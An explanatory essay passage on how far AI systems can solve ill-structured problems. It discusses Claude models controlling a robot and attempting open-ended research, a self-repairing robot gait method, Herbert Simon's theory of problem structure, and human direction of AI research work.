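Opus 4.7 failed at the final task. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but with too little control to bring it back. The programs that people wrote in 2025 had also failed. After some practice, people using the robot's controller could do it by watching the ball drift off course and correcting the next push. They had limited time for each correction because the ball was rolling, unlike players of a turn-based game, who can take as long as they like.

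The robot was an ordinary commercial product, so it was only partly new to Opus 4.7. The model quickly chose a good way to read the robot's sensors, where people had hesitated between several. It also used an outdated method for detecting objects until it found a way around the problem. Both facts suggest that it relied on what it had learned in training about such equipment. A robot with no documentation would better test whether a model can work out how an unfamiliar robot works from its signals.

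Ilie and colleagues note that none of the tasks required low-level control, so Claude never had to discover how to move a leg. It worked out how to obtain the camera and lidar signals and how to turn its commands into movement. People set the goal and divided it into tasks. During the trials, a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved each command and each move to the next task. Ilie and colleagues think Claude could very likely manage the fetching with more time and a better harness, which would mean somewhat more help from people.

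A robot can also face an unexpected change in its own body. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues presented a method that lets a six-legged robot keep walking after one of its legs breaks:

1. Before the robot goes into use, a program simulates the undamaged robot and stores thousands of different gaits, with the speed of each.
2. When damage slows the robot down, it tries the stored gait with the highest predicted speed.
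3. It measures how fast it actually went, and adjusts the predictions for that gait and for similar ones.
4. It repeats this until one of the gaits it has tried is nearly as fast as the best it can still expect.

The robot usually found a working gait in under two minutes, without diagnosing which leg was broken. It had to relearn only the effects of its movements. The designers had chosen speed as the goal, and they described each gait by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, which determined which gaits counted as similar. If the task had changed, for example from walking to carrying a box, the stored speeds would have been little help.

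### Problems that nobody has fully stated

In each of these tests, somebody had decided in advance what would count as success. Herbert Simon, one of the psychologists behind the experiments with monsters and globes, examined problems where nobody has done this in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). According to the paper, a well-structured problem must, among other things, have a definite test for a solution, and the solver must be able to represent the starting state, the goal and everything in between. A problem that lacks these is ill structured, although Simon saw no sharp boundary between the two kinds.

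Simon's main example was an architect designing a house. No test can identify a good house, and nobody can list all the possible designs. The architect begins with a few requirements, such as the budget, and remembers others as the design takes shape. While the architect works on one part, such as the heating, the problem is fairly well structured, but the result can change what the other parts have to achieve. Simon thought that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, and that computers could do this too, using methods researchers already understood.

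An unsolved problem can still be well structured. Mathematicians have long tried to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most some fixed distance apart, and a smaller distance makes a stronger result. For more than a decade, the smallest distance anyone had proven was 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240, and OpenAI reports that Astra then helped to reduce it to 186. Nobody knew beforehand how to reach 186, but mathematicians knew that a smaller number would be an improvement, and they can check the proof.

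Coding agents also do well at research when they have a number to improve. *AutoWorldModel-Bench* gives them a simple world model to improve, and they succeeded in 63 of 64 sessions. In 91 percent of sessions, the best change was a substantial one, such as a new objective or a new way of representing the environment, instead of an adjusted setting. The agents were thus choosing what another program should represent. However, a simple starting version is easy to beat, and the agents did not have to decide what to measure.

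*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on research questions without a numerical score. It used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer each question, and the researchers who wrote the papers judged the results.

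The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. But they made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. A lack of time probably doesn't fully explain these failures. In a notice beside Ilie and colleagues' post, Anthropic announced that Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days of largely independent work. That is a far larger project than most conference papers, but mathematicians had already proved the theorem, and the computer could check every step.

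Two papers are too few for a general conclusion, and people who have spent months on a question may undervalue an answer that doesn't resemble their own. The original authors still have an advantage over ordinary peer reviewers, because they know which approaches they tried and why those failed. In both cases, people gave the agents the question. The agents could design and run experiments, but they seem to have fallen short in deciding what evidence would answer the question.

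Anthropic reports more encouraging results for Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer restrictions. In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of the Opus models about 80 percent of the time. One hypothesis, about how a protein in the bacterium *E. coli* works, agreed with the findings of a laboratory studying the same problem independently. Proposing a hypothesis is part of giving a problem structure, so this work goes beyond engineering. But the comparison was with weaker models, not scientists, and Anthropic's staff chose which hypotheses to test in experiments.

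Choosing which questions deserve an answer is a further step, and people still do most of it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and added that "people still set our research priorities". Under this definition, people also have to make a task well defined before the system receives it. The system may be able to suggest sensible priorities, but a company has reasons to leave that decision to its staff even if a model could make it. For example, the choice commits money and computing for months, and nobody may know until much later whether it was right.
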